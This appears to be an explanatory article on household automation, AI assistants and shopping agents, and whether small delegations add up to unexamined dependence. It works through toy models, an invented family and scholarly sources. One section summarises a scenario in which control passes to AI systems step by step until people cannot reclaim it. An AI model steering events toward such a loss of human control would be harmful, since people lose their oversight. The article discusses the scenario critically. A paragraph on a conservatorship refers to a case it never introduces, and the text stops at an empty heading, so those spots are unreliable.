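# Household Automation and Unexamined Dependence on AI

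## What household automation is and what dependence would mean

Household automation is the use of devices and software to carry out domestic tasks, or make decisions about them, without a person doing each step. Examples include a heating timer and a program that compares dishwasher tablets and buys a box of them. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. In a home, the person who used to get up early to turn on the heating, or write the shopping list, may or may not still be able to do it.

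Delegation means letting a system do a task or make a choice that a household member would otherwise handle. A kitchen timer does one job for a few minutes and then stops. A heating schedule or a repeat order is a standing delegation, which keeps running until someone cancels it. That can be years after anyone last thought about it. Most of what households delegate is low-stakes, meaning that a single mistake, such as a delivery of the wrong oat milk, does little harm and is easy to put right.

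### From timers to shopping agents

The simplest devices follow a clock or a fixed rule. A plug-in timer turns the hall lamp on at six and off at eleven every day until someone moves the pins. A learning thermostat, such as Google's Nest, records when people turn the temperature up or down and builds a schedule from those adjustments, so the household has a schedule that nobody wrote. A robot vacuum maps the rooms with its sensors, plans a route and drives back to its charger. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, which reached many homes in the second half of the 2010s, turn a spoken command like "turn on the kitchen light" into one of a limited set of actions.

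The newer assistants run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. Amazon (2025) announced its version, Alexa+, in February 2025 and by July 2026 offered it to every customer in the US and Canada, free with a Prime membership. Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, opened in early access in October 2025 and has replaced Google Assistant on its speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*.

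People no longer need to know the right command to use these assistants. In Amazon's example, someone says "I'm chilly" and Alexa+ turns up the thermostat. One spoken sentence can also set up a routine that starts the coffee, brightens the bedroom lights and plays music at seven every morning. The assistant stores details such as a daughter being vegetarian or a partner avoiding gluten, and uses them when suggesting a restaurant. It can also book the table, order groceries or call a car. *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (ifun.de, 2026) describes developer tools that would let Alexa+ pick a washing programme from a description of the clothes.

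Nearly all of this evidence comes from the sellers. It reliably shows what is on the market, but it is weak evidence of how well any of it works in a kitchen with three people talking. Some features are still only promised. In its July 2026 update, Amazon uses the future tense to describe Alexa+ finding someone online to repair a broken oven, arranging the visit and reporting back without supervision.

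That last example describes an AI agent, an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies have pushed agents hardest in shopping. In May 2026 Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping. Its Scheduled Actions function researches products and puts them in a cart at set times for the customer to review, while Auto Buy completes a purchase once an item falls to a price the customer has named. *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (Axios, 2026) also reported both functions. A third function, Buy for Me, makes purchases from other online shops with the customer's stored address and card. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) noted that Meta has an agent named Muse and that OpenAI announced a rival, "dots", in September 2026.

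A few households use AI for much more than the occasional purchase. Axios' *AI moves into family life* mentions Jesse Genet, a former start-up chief executive with a blended family of seven children, whose AI agents shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. Genet is an outlier. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded just $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites figures showing that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Many people seem willing to take AI's advice about a purchase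 but still want to do the buying themselves.

### Four functions a machine can take over

Human-factors research has a standard way to separate giving advice from making a payment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. To buy coffee, for example, somebody has to notice that the tin is low, work out that it will last until Thursday, choose a brand, a shop and a price, and then place the order. A designer can automate each of these steps separately and to any degree.

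Home cameras can automate much of the first two without automating the others. A parent can ask Google's *Gemini for Home* what time the children got home, and the software searches hours or days of video for the answer. The parent still decides what to do if the children were late. The table places this and the other examples in the scheme.

| Example | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
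|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on a plug-in timer | Machine (clock only) | Nobody | Person, in advance | Machine |
| Learning thermostat | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless someone overrides it | Machine |
| Robot vacuum | Machine | Machine | Machine picks the route, person usually picks the hour | Machine |
| Voice command for a lamp | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| "I'm chilly", said to Alexa+ | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
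| Question about camera footage | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Fixed repeat grocery order | Nobody | Nobody | Person, in advance | Machine |
| Auto Buy at a target price | Machine | Machine | Person, in advance | Machine |
| Scheduled Action for children's snacks | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine fills the cart, person pays |

A Scheduled Action can hand over more of a shopping decision than Auto Buy does, even though Auto Buy spends money while nobody is watching. With Auto Buy, the customer has already chosen the product and the price. With a monthly Scheduled Action for healthy children's snacks, one of Amazon's own examples, the software decides what counts as healthy and which snacks go in the cart, though nothing is bought until someone checks out. A parent who pays without reading the list has let the software make the choice, perhaps without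 noticing.

This is also the difference between switching on a light and choosing what to buy. When a voice assistant turns on a lamp, the person has already decided they want light, and the machine saves them a walk across the room. Choosing groceries draws on knowledge of prices, what the children will eat, and what is already in the cupboard, which people learn largely by doing the shopping. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The family member who did the shopping now checks the machine's choices, or nobody checks them.

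Amazon wants to automate more of the sequence. In *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*, Gerut (2025) quotes Panos Panay, the company's head of devices, as saying that if a family orders groceries often enough, Alexa can ultimately "just order ahead of time". The family would then perform none of the four functions. Other products reduce the person's role less. A speaker with a camera, which Amazon put on sale in October, can recognise a cereal box to help someone reorder it (Amazon, 2026). Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* that Amazon Wallet lets people pay for bookings by voice.

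### Use, habit, reliance, dependence, lock-in

People often say "dependent" when they mean something milder, such as use, habit or reliance. A family uses a repeat grocery order if it lets one run this week. It has a habit once the order goes through each time without anyone deliberating about it. It relies on the order once it plans around it, so that nobody keeps spare pasta or leaves an hour free on Saturday for the supermarket. Such reliance can be sensible if the deliveries turn up.

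A household depends on a system when losing it would cause significant problems because the household no longer has the skill to do the task, an alternative to the system, or both. How often people use something is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. For example, people who use an electric kettle several times a day could boil water in a pan if it broke.

Lock-in differs from dependence because it concerns leaving a provider rather than losing the system. A household is locked in if it would now prefer another option but stays with its provider because of switching costs. These are the money, time and lost data involved in changing provider or going back to manual operation. For example, a family might be able to shop without an app but still use a more expensive supermarket because that supermarket's app holds four years of lists.

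### The removal test

We can find out whether a household depends on a system by imagining that the system vanished tomorrow and asking what the household would lose in money, time, skill and safety.

The test needs one correction. A washing machine would do terribly on it, but mostly because washing machines are useful: a family without one would be scrubbing shirts whether or not it had ever owned one. The right comparison is with the same household today, had it never adopted the system:

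dependence = cost of the task after removal − cost of the task today if the household had never delegated it

Suppose the fortnightly shop takes 90 minutes for a family that has always done it, and would take 120 for a family that has just lost its repeat order and forgotten what it normally buys. The order was saving the second family 90 minutes. The extra 30 minutes are due to dependence, and they shrink with each trip. The same subtraction works, more roughly, for the other three kinds of loss, but there is no obvious way to weigh a higher gas bill against a broken hip, so it is better to keep the four results separate.

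In an invented example, Marta and Joel live with their six-year-old daughter and Joel's father Henrik, who is 81 and sleeps on the ground floor. Joel set up a heating schedule in an app four winters ago. Henrik has a voice-controlled lamp by the bed. A supermarket delivers the same 31 items every second Thursday.

If the heating schedule vanished, the family could still set the thermostat by hand each morning and evening, which takes no more skill than pressing an arrow. They would sometimes forget at night, which might add $15 a month to the winter gas bill. Not all of that is due to dependence, because a family that had always worked the heating by hand would sometimes forget too. Safety is a greater concern, because a family used to manual heating notices when the house is cold at bedtime, and this one has stopped checking. That would be a real risk to Henrik for the first few nights of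 a cold spell, until the family learned to check again.

Losing the lamp would matter little to Marta. It would cost her almost no money and add a few seconds to her day. But Henrik gets up at three in the morning, and the only other switch is by the door, across a dark room. Marta gave away his ordinary bedside lamp when the new one came. Without that alternative, Henrik depends on the new lamp by the definition, and he could fall if he lost it. A $12 lamp with a switch on the cord would end the dependence in an afternoon.

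The grocery order saves the most time of the three but creates little dependence, because there is a shop ten minutes' walk away. Neither Marta nor Joel knows what they pay for rice or how much of it they use, so the first few trips would go badly, but no one would go hungry. If the shop closed, perhaps because most of the street now gets deliveries, the family would be more dependent on the order without having done anything differently. They are also mildly locked in if another supermarket would charge them $20 less for the same delivery and they don't switch because retyping 31 items is tedious.

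So the household is not very dependent, with one serious exception that looking only at money and time would never have revealed. But if the heating, the lamp and the order all run through the same account, a closed account or a long outage removes all three together. If that happens on a cold evening when the fridge is empty, the harm is greater than the item-by-item answers suggest. The test therefore has to cover the whole set as well as each part.

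### What would make dependence unexamined

Unexamined dependence is dependence that grew without anyone weighing it as a whole. Joel thought about the heating schedule when he set it up, Marta thought about the lamp, and each decision was reasonable. But nobody asked how much the household relied on all three delegations, or who in the house would suffer if they failed together. One sign of this is that no one could list the standing delegations from memory or say who had set up which.

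Dependence can be deep and still fully examined. Someone who cannot use their hands may run an entire flat by voice after considering the risks and arranging a backup. A home full of gadgets that nobody has reviewed may pass the removal test easily, which leaves little to examine. An examination can also go out of date. Henrik's lamp was a convenience when he could still cross the room safely in the dark, but he came to need it as he aged.

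Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios that when one person chooses to engage with AI, its presence "affects everyone in the household." Joel could carefully weigh every system in the house, and Henrik could still be living with a dependence he had no part in accepting. Joel's review would satisfy the definition above, which requires only that someone do the weighing, but a household could reasonably ask for a stricter standard.

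The central question is whether small, low-stakes delegations build up into this kind of dependence and, if they do, whether that is an early sign of gradual disempowerment. This is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. One view is that each handover makes the next one easier, so dependence grows without anyone choosing it. Another is that this is ordinary offloading that corrects itself, because people drop what fails or annoys them and relearn what they need. A third is that habits matter little, and that companies build the dependence through defaults, subscriptions and products that are hard to leave.

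## The view that small delegations add up to dependence

People who hold this view think households become dependent on machines because the machines work well. Suppose Marta asks an assistant what to cook on a Tuesday, and it suggests a lentil soup that everyone eats. She now has a little more reason to trust its suggestions, and one evening's less practice at planning a meal from what is in the fridge. Both changes make her more likely to ask again on Wednesday. In this delegation loop, good results raise trust and reduce practice, and both make the next delegation more likely.

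If the loop exists, a better assistant does not protect against it. An assistant that proposed something inedible once a week would keep Marta in practice, because she would have to step in. A good one gives her no reason to step in, so she loses the practice that would help her notice when a suggestion is slightly wrong for her family, such as a third salty dinner in one week for a man of 81.

Every step in this story is sensible, since nobody should agonise over a Tuesday dinner. The worry is that a few years of such steps could add up to a handover that Marta would have refused if someone had proposed it all at once.

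One defender of the argument, writing in 2026, gave about an 80% chance that the loop is real and that good advice drives it. The same writer gave only about a 40% chance that the loop causes a lasting loss of control over one's life, rather than being ordinary and useful offloading. The writer based the 80% on watching the loop over their own week, which is weak evidence about other people. But giving the two claims different odds makes sense, because a person could ask for dinner ideas every night for ten years and come to no harm. If lasting harm can come only through the loop, an overall chance of 40% implies a 50% chance of lasting harm once the loop is running.

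### Why a reversible choice can become sticky

The loop matters mainly because it can be harder to leave than to enter. People can still cancel a repeat order in a minute, but going back to doing the task themselves can get harder. A toy model, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, shows how this can happen.

Call the household's own skill at a task *s*, the quality of the assistant's work *q*, and the value of the effort it saves *e*. All three are on one scale, where 1.0 is how well a practised household does the job. The household delegates when

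*q* + *e* > *s*

With *q* = 0.8, *e* = 0.3 and *s* = 1.0, the left side comes to 1.1, so the household delegates. The assistant does the job worse than the family does, but the family accepts slightly worse groceries in return for a free Saturday morning.

Now suppose that unused skill falls by 10% a month, so that after *t* months *s* = 0.9^*t*. After four months, it has fallen from 1.00 to about 0.66. Suppose the service then gets worse, perhaps because the supermarket adds a fee and starts making odd substitutions, and the assistant's net value, *q* + *e*, drops from 1.1 to 0.7. A household that signed up yesterday takes the task back, because its own skill is still 1.0, but one that has gone four months without practice stays, because 0.7 is still better than its 0.66.

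Both households face the same assistant at the same price and differ only in how well they would manage without it. The one that stays is right to stay this month, because 0.7 is better than 0.66. But it is worse off than if it had never delegated, and the longer it stays, the worse the service it will accept. By the removal test, its dependence is 0.34, because if the assistant vanished in month four, the household would manage 0.66 instead of the 1.0 it would have managed had it never delegated.

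How much this matters depends on how fast skill comes back. Suppose practice restores 0.1 a month, up to the original 1.0, while the assistant stays at 0.7. The last column of the table gives the month by which a household that took the task back would be ahead overall, counting the early months when it did worse than the assistant.

| Months without practice | Skill left | Takes the task back at once? | Ahead overall by |
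|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Yes | Month 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | Yes | Month 1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | No | Month 2 |
| 6 | 0.53 | No | Month 5 |
| 12 | 0.28 | No | Month 10 |

At four months, the household is stuck only if it is short-sighted. Cancelling would lose it 0.04 in the first month and gain it 0.06 in the second, so a household that thought two months ahead would cancel. After a year, the obstacle is more serious, because few people would accept ten months of muddled shopping before they came out ahead.

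The model leaves out trust. A real household compares its skill with what it *believes* the assistant is worth. If Joel no longer checks the deliveries, he may go on believing 1.1 long after the true value has dropped to 0.7, and never make the comparison. Inattention could therefore keep a household delegating even if nobody had lost any skill.

The model also covers only one task. For dependence to build up across a home, trusting an assistant with dinners would have to make Marta readier to trust it with the shopping, and then with the family budget. Defenders of the loop believe this happens because her general readiness to delegate grows, but that is a separate claim that the arithmetic doesn't support.

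### How one delegation might lead to others

In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) describe how such a spread could happen through what they call creep, in which people who accept a technology for one purpose find it easier to accept for the next. Their main example is GPS. Drivers accepted location tracking because it helped them get where they were going. By the time apps appeared that show friends where someone is, a phone that constantly reported its position seemed normal. Frischmann and Selinger think such an app would have been much harder to sell if it had been the first GPS product. This is plausible but hard to check, because GPS products didn't arrive in that order.

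Their household example is Amazon's Echo speaker. They quote the technology writer Farhad Manjoo, who used it in so many mundane moments that he thought it was well on its way to becoming his "household's brain".

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, a book about gently steering people's choices, have little patience with slippery slope arguments and think we should judge each proposal on its merits instead of speculating about where it might lead. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a slippery slope argument can be good if it names a plausible mechanism that leads from each step to the next and explains why we should take that mechanism seriously. They also think that judging steps one at a time causes the problem, because "trillions of perfectly rational choices" could add up to a world that nobody chose. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder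 gains by adding another sheep but the herders together ruin the pasture.

The comparison with a shared pasture only partly fits a home. A herder who adds a sheep mostly harms other herders, but when Joel automates the heating, he loses practice at running it himself, so he has a motive to notice and stop. The comparison fits better when the harm falls on other people, as when so many households on a street switch to deliveries that the shop some neighbours still walked to closes.

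Frischmann and Selinger also borrow a thought experiment in which an evil, technophobic monarch bans everything made by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google's parent company. They treat the misery that would follow as a sign of how deeply people depend on these firms. This is the removal test without the subtraction, so it counts plain usefulness as dependence. Elsewhere in the book they acknowledge that giving up a skill can be worthwhile. Few people today can use a fishing spear, for example, but nets let fewer people catch more fish with less work.

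### Why a household might not notice

Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, argues that devices rearrange the life around them, and that we miss this because we tend to think of all technology as something we can put down again, like a hammer. Hardly any of the families who bought early television sets meant to use them as babysitters. Winner puts Americans' viewing in the 1980s at seven hours a day, a forecast that people in the 1930s would have laughed at. A family could switch its set off, but it still lived among colleagues and schoolchildren who talked about last night's programmes.

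Winner calls this inattention "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People judge a new device on narrow grounds, such as whether it is convenient or works better than the old one, and discover its wider effects later. He compares this to signing a contract and only then learning the terms. He prefers this idea to technological determinism, the belief that inventions drive social change and people have no control over it. He thinks people have choices but mostly fail to examine them. If he is right, people can avoid this kind of dependence.

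Winner's earlier book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), describes a subtler change he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Similarly, Marta's wish to feed her family well could turn into a wish for a reliable delivery slot, and dinner could become whatever the family can make from the 31 items on the list.

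The toy model cannot represent this because it fixes the standard at 1.0. A family whose wants had adapted would have a lower standard. After some years, they might sincerely prefer the 31 items and feel no shortfall. The change would be hard to detect even with the removal test, which measures what people would lose, because these people now want less.

It is hard to say whether that would be a harm. Tastes change for many reasons, and being content with a short shopping list is no great loss. *Autonomous Technology* treats such needs as real, since someone who says they must have an automatic garage door opener does feel the need. Winner objects that the need did not arise independently of the system that serves it. Most of his cases are very large organisations, such as power companies, aircraft makers and NASA, so applying the idea to a family's shopping is an extrapolation.

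If the change is gradual, there may be no single delegation that anyone could identify as one too many. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, admit that it is hard to know when technology has gone too far. They want societies to protect a "freedom to be off", a real possibility of living without constant connection, which costs $12 in the case of Henrik's bedside light.

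### How far the loop might run

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, starts from the fact that making decisions is tiring. He imagines an AI far more capable than today's that offers to relieve people of this fatigue in exchange for their autonomy, and he expects many to accept. He thinks people have already begun to outsource low-stakes choices, since Spotify picks songs for them and Netflix picks shows. Dating may follow, as the chief executive of the dating app Bumble has explored having users' chatbots "date" each other to see whether the users are compatible.

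The AI in Krook's scenario gives excellent advice and never turns against anyone. The problem is that its advice is so good that people who insist on deciding for themselves have to accept a worse result. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court hands control of a person's affairs to a guardian.

He takes those 13 years as a hint that people who gave up their decisions might need a long time to relearn how to make them. The case doesn't support this. Spears toured the world during the conservatorship, and a court order kept her in it regardless of her abilities. A household can go back to choosing its own groceries without a court's permission. Her case is better evidence of how it feels when someone else decides everything.

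Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. That is plausible for decisions about whom to marry or what work to do, but hard to believe for decisions about dishwasher tablets. Krook himself cites a study of insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Someone who gave up driving for that level of safety might well lose the skill, but could still have made the right choice.

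*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security paper, describes a similar loop in the economy, which it calls "self-reinforcing dependence". In its scenario, AI systems start by writing emails and handling administration, and later supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any person to manage. Because they set a faster pace, people need still more AI to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take back command, and switching the systems off would cost too much. Control passes to the machines without anyone seizing power, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

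The loop that Hendrycks and colleagues describe clearly resembles Marta's Tuesdays, but it is driven by competition, because a firm that refuses to use AI loses out to firms that use it. A family that plans its own dinners loses half an hour but has no rival to fear, so the household loop has to depend on convenience, which is a much weaker force. That could change if other people's shopping agents took every cheap delivery slot within seconds, because a family without an agent would then be at a disadvantage. The passage is also a forecast, so it cannot show that such a loop already exists in any household.

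### Where the argument could fail

The loop depends on a skill that people can lose, and many household tasks hardly involve one. People don't forget how to push a vacuum cleaner or press the arrow on a thermostat. For these tasks, *s* stays at 1.0 in the model, and the family takes the job back as soon as the machine stops being worth using. Most of what timers, robot vacuums and voice-controlled lamps do is of this kind.

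The argument is stronger for tasks that involve judgement, such as planning meals, keeping to a budget or recognising a bad deal. Its defenders therefore worry more about AI assistants than about older devices. A calculator only does arithmetic, but people can ask a general assistant what to do about almost anything.

The speed of relearning matters just as much. The steady 10% monthly decline is made up. Real skills might fade quickly at first and then level off, or they might come back after two trips to the supermarket, in which case a household could leave the loop almost whenever it liked. Researchers would have to measure skill loss to find out, and the answer probably differs from task to task. It may also differ between generations, because Joel and Marta could relearn how to shop, while their six-year-old daughter, if she grows up with the repeat order, would be learning for the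 first time.

Finally, the loop depends on mistakes staying hidden, because visible errors lower trust and force someone to practise the task. A family will notice the same day if the heating fails, but could overpay for years on a repeat grocery order that costs 12% more than the same basket elsewhere. If the view is right, dependence should be concentrated in tasks that need judgement and whose errors are hard to see. Grocery choices and household finances fit that description much better than lighting does.

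### What would refute it

This view risks becoming impossible to disprove. If every step feels fine and nothing warns people that they are losing control, then even a contented household can count as evidence of growing dependence. Defenders of the view therefore need to say in advance which findings would change their minds.

If satisfied households handed over a few tasks in the first months and then stopped, that would seriously weaken the claim that delegation spreads. Unhappy households that stop are weak evidence against it, because the view holds that good results lead people to delegate more. The claim that good advice drives this process would fail if people randomly assigned a more accurate assistant delegated no more than others and checked its work just as often.

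Stickiness is harder to test. If a shopping service raises its fee and two-year customers cancel as readily as two-week customers, that would count against the toy model. But if the two-year customers stayed, it wouldn't prove the model right, because people who last two years are mostly those who liked the service to begin with. A company could avoid this problem by using a lottery to decide who gets access first and who waits a year.

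Even then, long-standing customers might stay because moving their lists and settings is a nuisance, which would be lock-in rather than lost skill. A study could help separate these explanations by comparing, on the same account, a task that takes judgement, such as choosing groceries, with one that takes none, such as switching on a lamp. If people were equally reluctant to take back either task, lost skill could not be the main reason.

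## The view that household offloading is ordinary and corrects itself

People who hold this view can accept that Marta will get worse at planning dinners if an assistant plans them for her, but they don't think it matters much. Households have always handed small jobs to tools, shops, servants and each other, and they take a job back when the arrangement stops suiting them.

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead gave a classic defence of offloading in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He rejected the advice that we should always think about what we are doing. In his view, civilization progresses as people increase the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses, can be made only a few times, and should be saved for decisive moments.

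Whitehead was writing about algebra, though, and his remark supports relying on habits more than it supports relying on machines. Open Horizons' *Whitehead's Introduction to Mathematics* explains that he was describing how good notation lets a mathematician move through an argument "almost mechanically by the eye". Someone who solves equations this way still does the working and so stays in practice, whereas a family with a repeat order no longer thinks about the shopping or does it.

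### Tools as parts of a mind

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

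If Clark and Chalmers are right, relying on a tool need not make someone less capable, because the tool is part of what that person thinks with. Someone could take Otto's notebook away, but brains also fail, for example when people are drunk. Clark and Chalmers care whether the information is usually there when Otto needs it. They think another person could play the same role as the notebook, such as a partner in a very interdependent couple. Many homes already work like this. If only Joel knows when the boiler needs servicing, Marta has delegated remembering it to him without any machine.

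Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. They admit that the last condition is debatable, but it matters in a home because it makes their argument work better for tools that store a household's decisions than for tools that make them. The family's list of 31 groceries meets the condition if someone once chose every item, but a basket of children's snacks picked by software does not.

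The extended mind thesis also makes losing a tool more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as bad as interfering with the person. A family that keeps part of its memory in a company's account would then have more to lose if the company closed the account. The thesis is a reason not to see reliance on tools as a weakness, but it doesn't show that the reliance is safe.

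### When outsourcing a task loses something

Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, turns Whitehead's remark into an argument about software. Mental effort is limited, so spending it on trivial matters leaves less for important ones. On this argument, AI assistants reduce the effort that trivial matters take, so it would be good to outsource more to them.

Nicholas Carr, who criticises automation in *The Glass Cage* (2014), thinks this overlooks what happens to people's abilities. If relying on assistants weakens the mind, people won't have the spare capacity that offloading is supposed to give them. Carr cites an experiment in which Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues gave people a logic puzzle about getting missionaries across a river without cannibals eating them. People whose software showed the permitted moves were faster at first, but those without help later made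 fewer wrong moves and, eight months on, were better at remembering how to solve the puzzle.

Danaher accepts that unused skills fade, but thinks the benefits often outweigh the loss. He found budgeting mind-numbing and had failed at it several times. Then his bank began sorting his spending into categories and suggesting ways to save. He no longer tries to keep track in his head, and he saves more each month. The removal test supports him here, because he never had much skill to lose and would be roughly where he was before if the bank withdrew the software.

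Danaher argues that whether people lose anything by handing off a task depends on why the task is worth doing. Splitting a restaurant bill matters only because people need the right answer, so they lose nothing by letting a phone do the division. Danaher also finds it acceptable that the owner of a robot vacuum can't take much pride in the clean floor. But when someone sends a partner an "I love you" message, part of its value can be that the sender is thinking of them at that moment. Danaher recommends staying in practice if doing the task matters for its own sake, or if there is a high risk of losing the assistant.

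By this standard, Marta and Joel could safely hand over the job of buying dishwasher tablets. They might want to keep choosing Henrik's birthday present, since he would probably like to know someone had thought about it. They could hand over meal planning or keep it, because one of them may enjoy it and the other may find it a chore.

Danaher also points out that people already do a great deal without thinking. Someone can reply "I love you" out of habit, and it is hard to explain why that is fine if an automated message is not. Similarly, a shopper who takes the same 31 items off the shelves every fortnight exercises little judgement, so a repeat order may replace less judgement than it seems to. But the habitual shopper still sees other brands and their prices, which gives them a chance to change their mind.

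This approach works only if someone applies it. Danaher urges people to consider the wider setting in which they think and act, but his principles mostly apply to one task at a time. The heating schedule, the lamp and the grocery order could each satisfy them and still fail together on a cold night.

### How homes came to depend on gas and electricity

Households handed much more work to electric appliances than they are now handing to AI. In the United States, about 24% of homes had electricity in 1917 and about four-fifths had it by 1930, according to Cowan's *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976). A 1929 survey of 100 Ford employees found that 98 had electric irons and 49 had washing machines.

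The dependence that followed was deep. Cowan (1983) writes in *More Work for Mother* that a pre-industrial family could, if it had to, supply its own needs year after year, while very few could do so now. Someone in an eighteenth-century house probably knew how to mix mortar and replace a brick that fell out of the fireplace, but a family today probably has neither the knowledge nor the tools to fix a loose coil in an electric oven. Even with a recipe for bread, most people could not grow the wheat, keep yeast alive or build an oven.

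Yet Cowan writes in *Less Work For Mother?*, an essay in the history magazine Invention & Technology, that nobody who has tried to wash a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to return to the scrubboard. She also rejects going back in her book's conclusion, which Weber State University's *Women's Studies 2050 Spring 2003* (2003) quotes, and complains there about "the senseless tyranny of spotless shirts and immaculate floors".

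Nobody chose this arrangement as a whole, however. Families bought an iron, then a washing machine, then a new stove. Cowan sees no reason why it had to turn out this way, and imagines a society with communal kitchens and nurseries but a smithy in every backyard. She argues that other systems could have eliminated the housewife's labour, but that most Americans rejected them because they would have eliminated the home as well. People therefore had some say in the outcome, though rejecting communal kitchens did not amount to deciding to rely on a power grid.

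Both sides can therefore use this history. It shows that people can be glad of a dependence they never planned, and that a series of sensible purchases can produce one that very few households could now give up. Households have mostly been fine because the gas and electricity kept coming, not because they corrected the dependence by relearning the old skills.

The history of housework offers less support for Whitehead's hope that people will save their effort for something better. According to Invention & Technology, early studies found that American housewives did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week, and the figure was about the same half a century later. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Washing had become easier, so families did more of it. They changed the sheets more often, and men gave up detachable collars, which meant washing the whole shirt. By the 1980s the average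 housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

The work also moved from one person to another. Families that owned a washing machine stopped paying a laundress or a commercial laundry, and the housewife did the washing herself. Once enough women could drive, grocers and bakers stopped delivering. One expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Grocery delivery, which Marta and Joel use, has since returned, but this correction was very slow.

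Housework had also become much less exhausting, which a count of hours doesn't show. Cowan thinks this helped women take paid jobs without ruining their health, though most took them because they needed the money. Women with full-time jobs cut their housework to about 35 hours a week. Some of the saved effort clearly went elsewhere, but much of it went into keeping shirts cleaner. An assistant that makes ordering effortless could similarly lead a family to order more.

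### Why bad delegations might end by themselves

The self-correction argument is more convincing for a shopping list than for a power grid. If an assistant orders the wrong oat milk, someone notices at breakfast and changes the order. The mistake costs about $3, so nobody has to foresee it.

People also stop delegating out of irritation, even when the assistant has made no dramatic mistake. Abigail Barnes, a Londoner interviewed in the BBC's *Have we fallen out of love with voice assistants?*, began with an Alexa in the kitchen and added another in the bedroom a few months later. She used them for lights, timers, a fan and audiobooks. Then they began to interrupt her with delivery notices and requests to review purchases. She would ask several times for the lights to go off, then get up and turn them off herself. She now keeps the assistant in a drawer, although she misses it and might try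 again. Her use spread at first, as the delegation loop predicts, but she was still able to stop.

Her case shows how the correction can work, but not how many people abandon such devices. Her irritation was a response to nuisance, which is a poor measure of harm. She might have kept a quiet device that overcharged her.

A rough calculation shows why noticing matters. If a mistake costs *c* each time, and the family has a chance *p* of noticing and fixing it each time, then on average

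loss before correction = *c* / *p*

A household mistake that costs little once can become expensive if it repeats and is hard to notice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the wrong oat milk costs $3 and the family has a 90% chance of noticing each time. They will lose $3.33 on average before they catch the mistake. If a repeat order costs $12 more than the same basket elsewhere, and they have a 2% chance of noticing per delivery, they will lose $600 on average, over nearly two years of fortnightly deliveries.

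Offloading household tasks is also supposed to leave people more attention for what matters. Danaher draws on research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that people short of money or time become so absorbed by the shortage that they think less well about other things. He suggests that assistants could take over some of this burden. That is plausible, and it means that families under the most strain may have the most to gain. But the research doesn't test whether an assistant restores the attention that scarcity drains.

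### Delegation that makes people more independent

Some disabled and older people would have to ask another person to do a task if they couldn't delegate it to a machine. Someone who can't reach a light switch, for example, may be able to turn on a lamp by voice instead of waiting for help, which gives them more control over their day.

The available testimony is favourable but comes from interested parties. Eric Saarnio, an Amazon executive, told the BBC that Alexa is "a game changer" for people with dementia, ADHD, sight problems or limited mobility. Angela Boxall, who runs the care-home group Majesticare, described residents choosing their own music, making video calls to relatives and asking for a drink by voice. Neither offered study results. It is fairly obvious that being able to operate a lamp helps someone who couldn't before, but it is harder to know how well the devices work for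 a person with dementia.

What happens to the human help partly determines whether these users become dependent on the device. If a resident's speaker breaks and a carer still looks in every hour, the resident has lost something useful but is no worse off than before they had it, so by the removal test they were not dependent on it. If the home had cut those visits because residents could now call for help through the speaker, the same fault would leave the resident worse off than if the speaker had never arrived. Families lost their laundresses in much the same way, when washing machines took over the work.

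### Judgement and hidden mistakes

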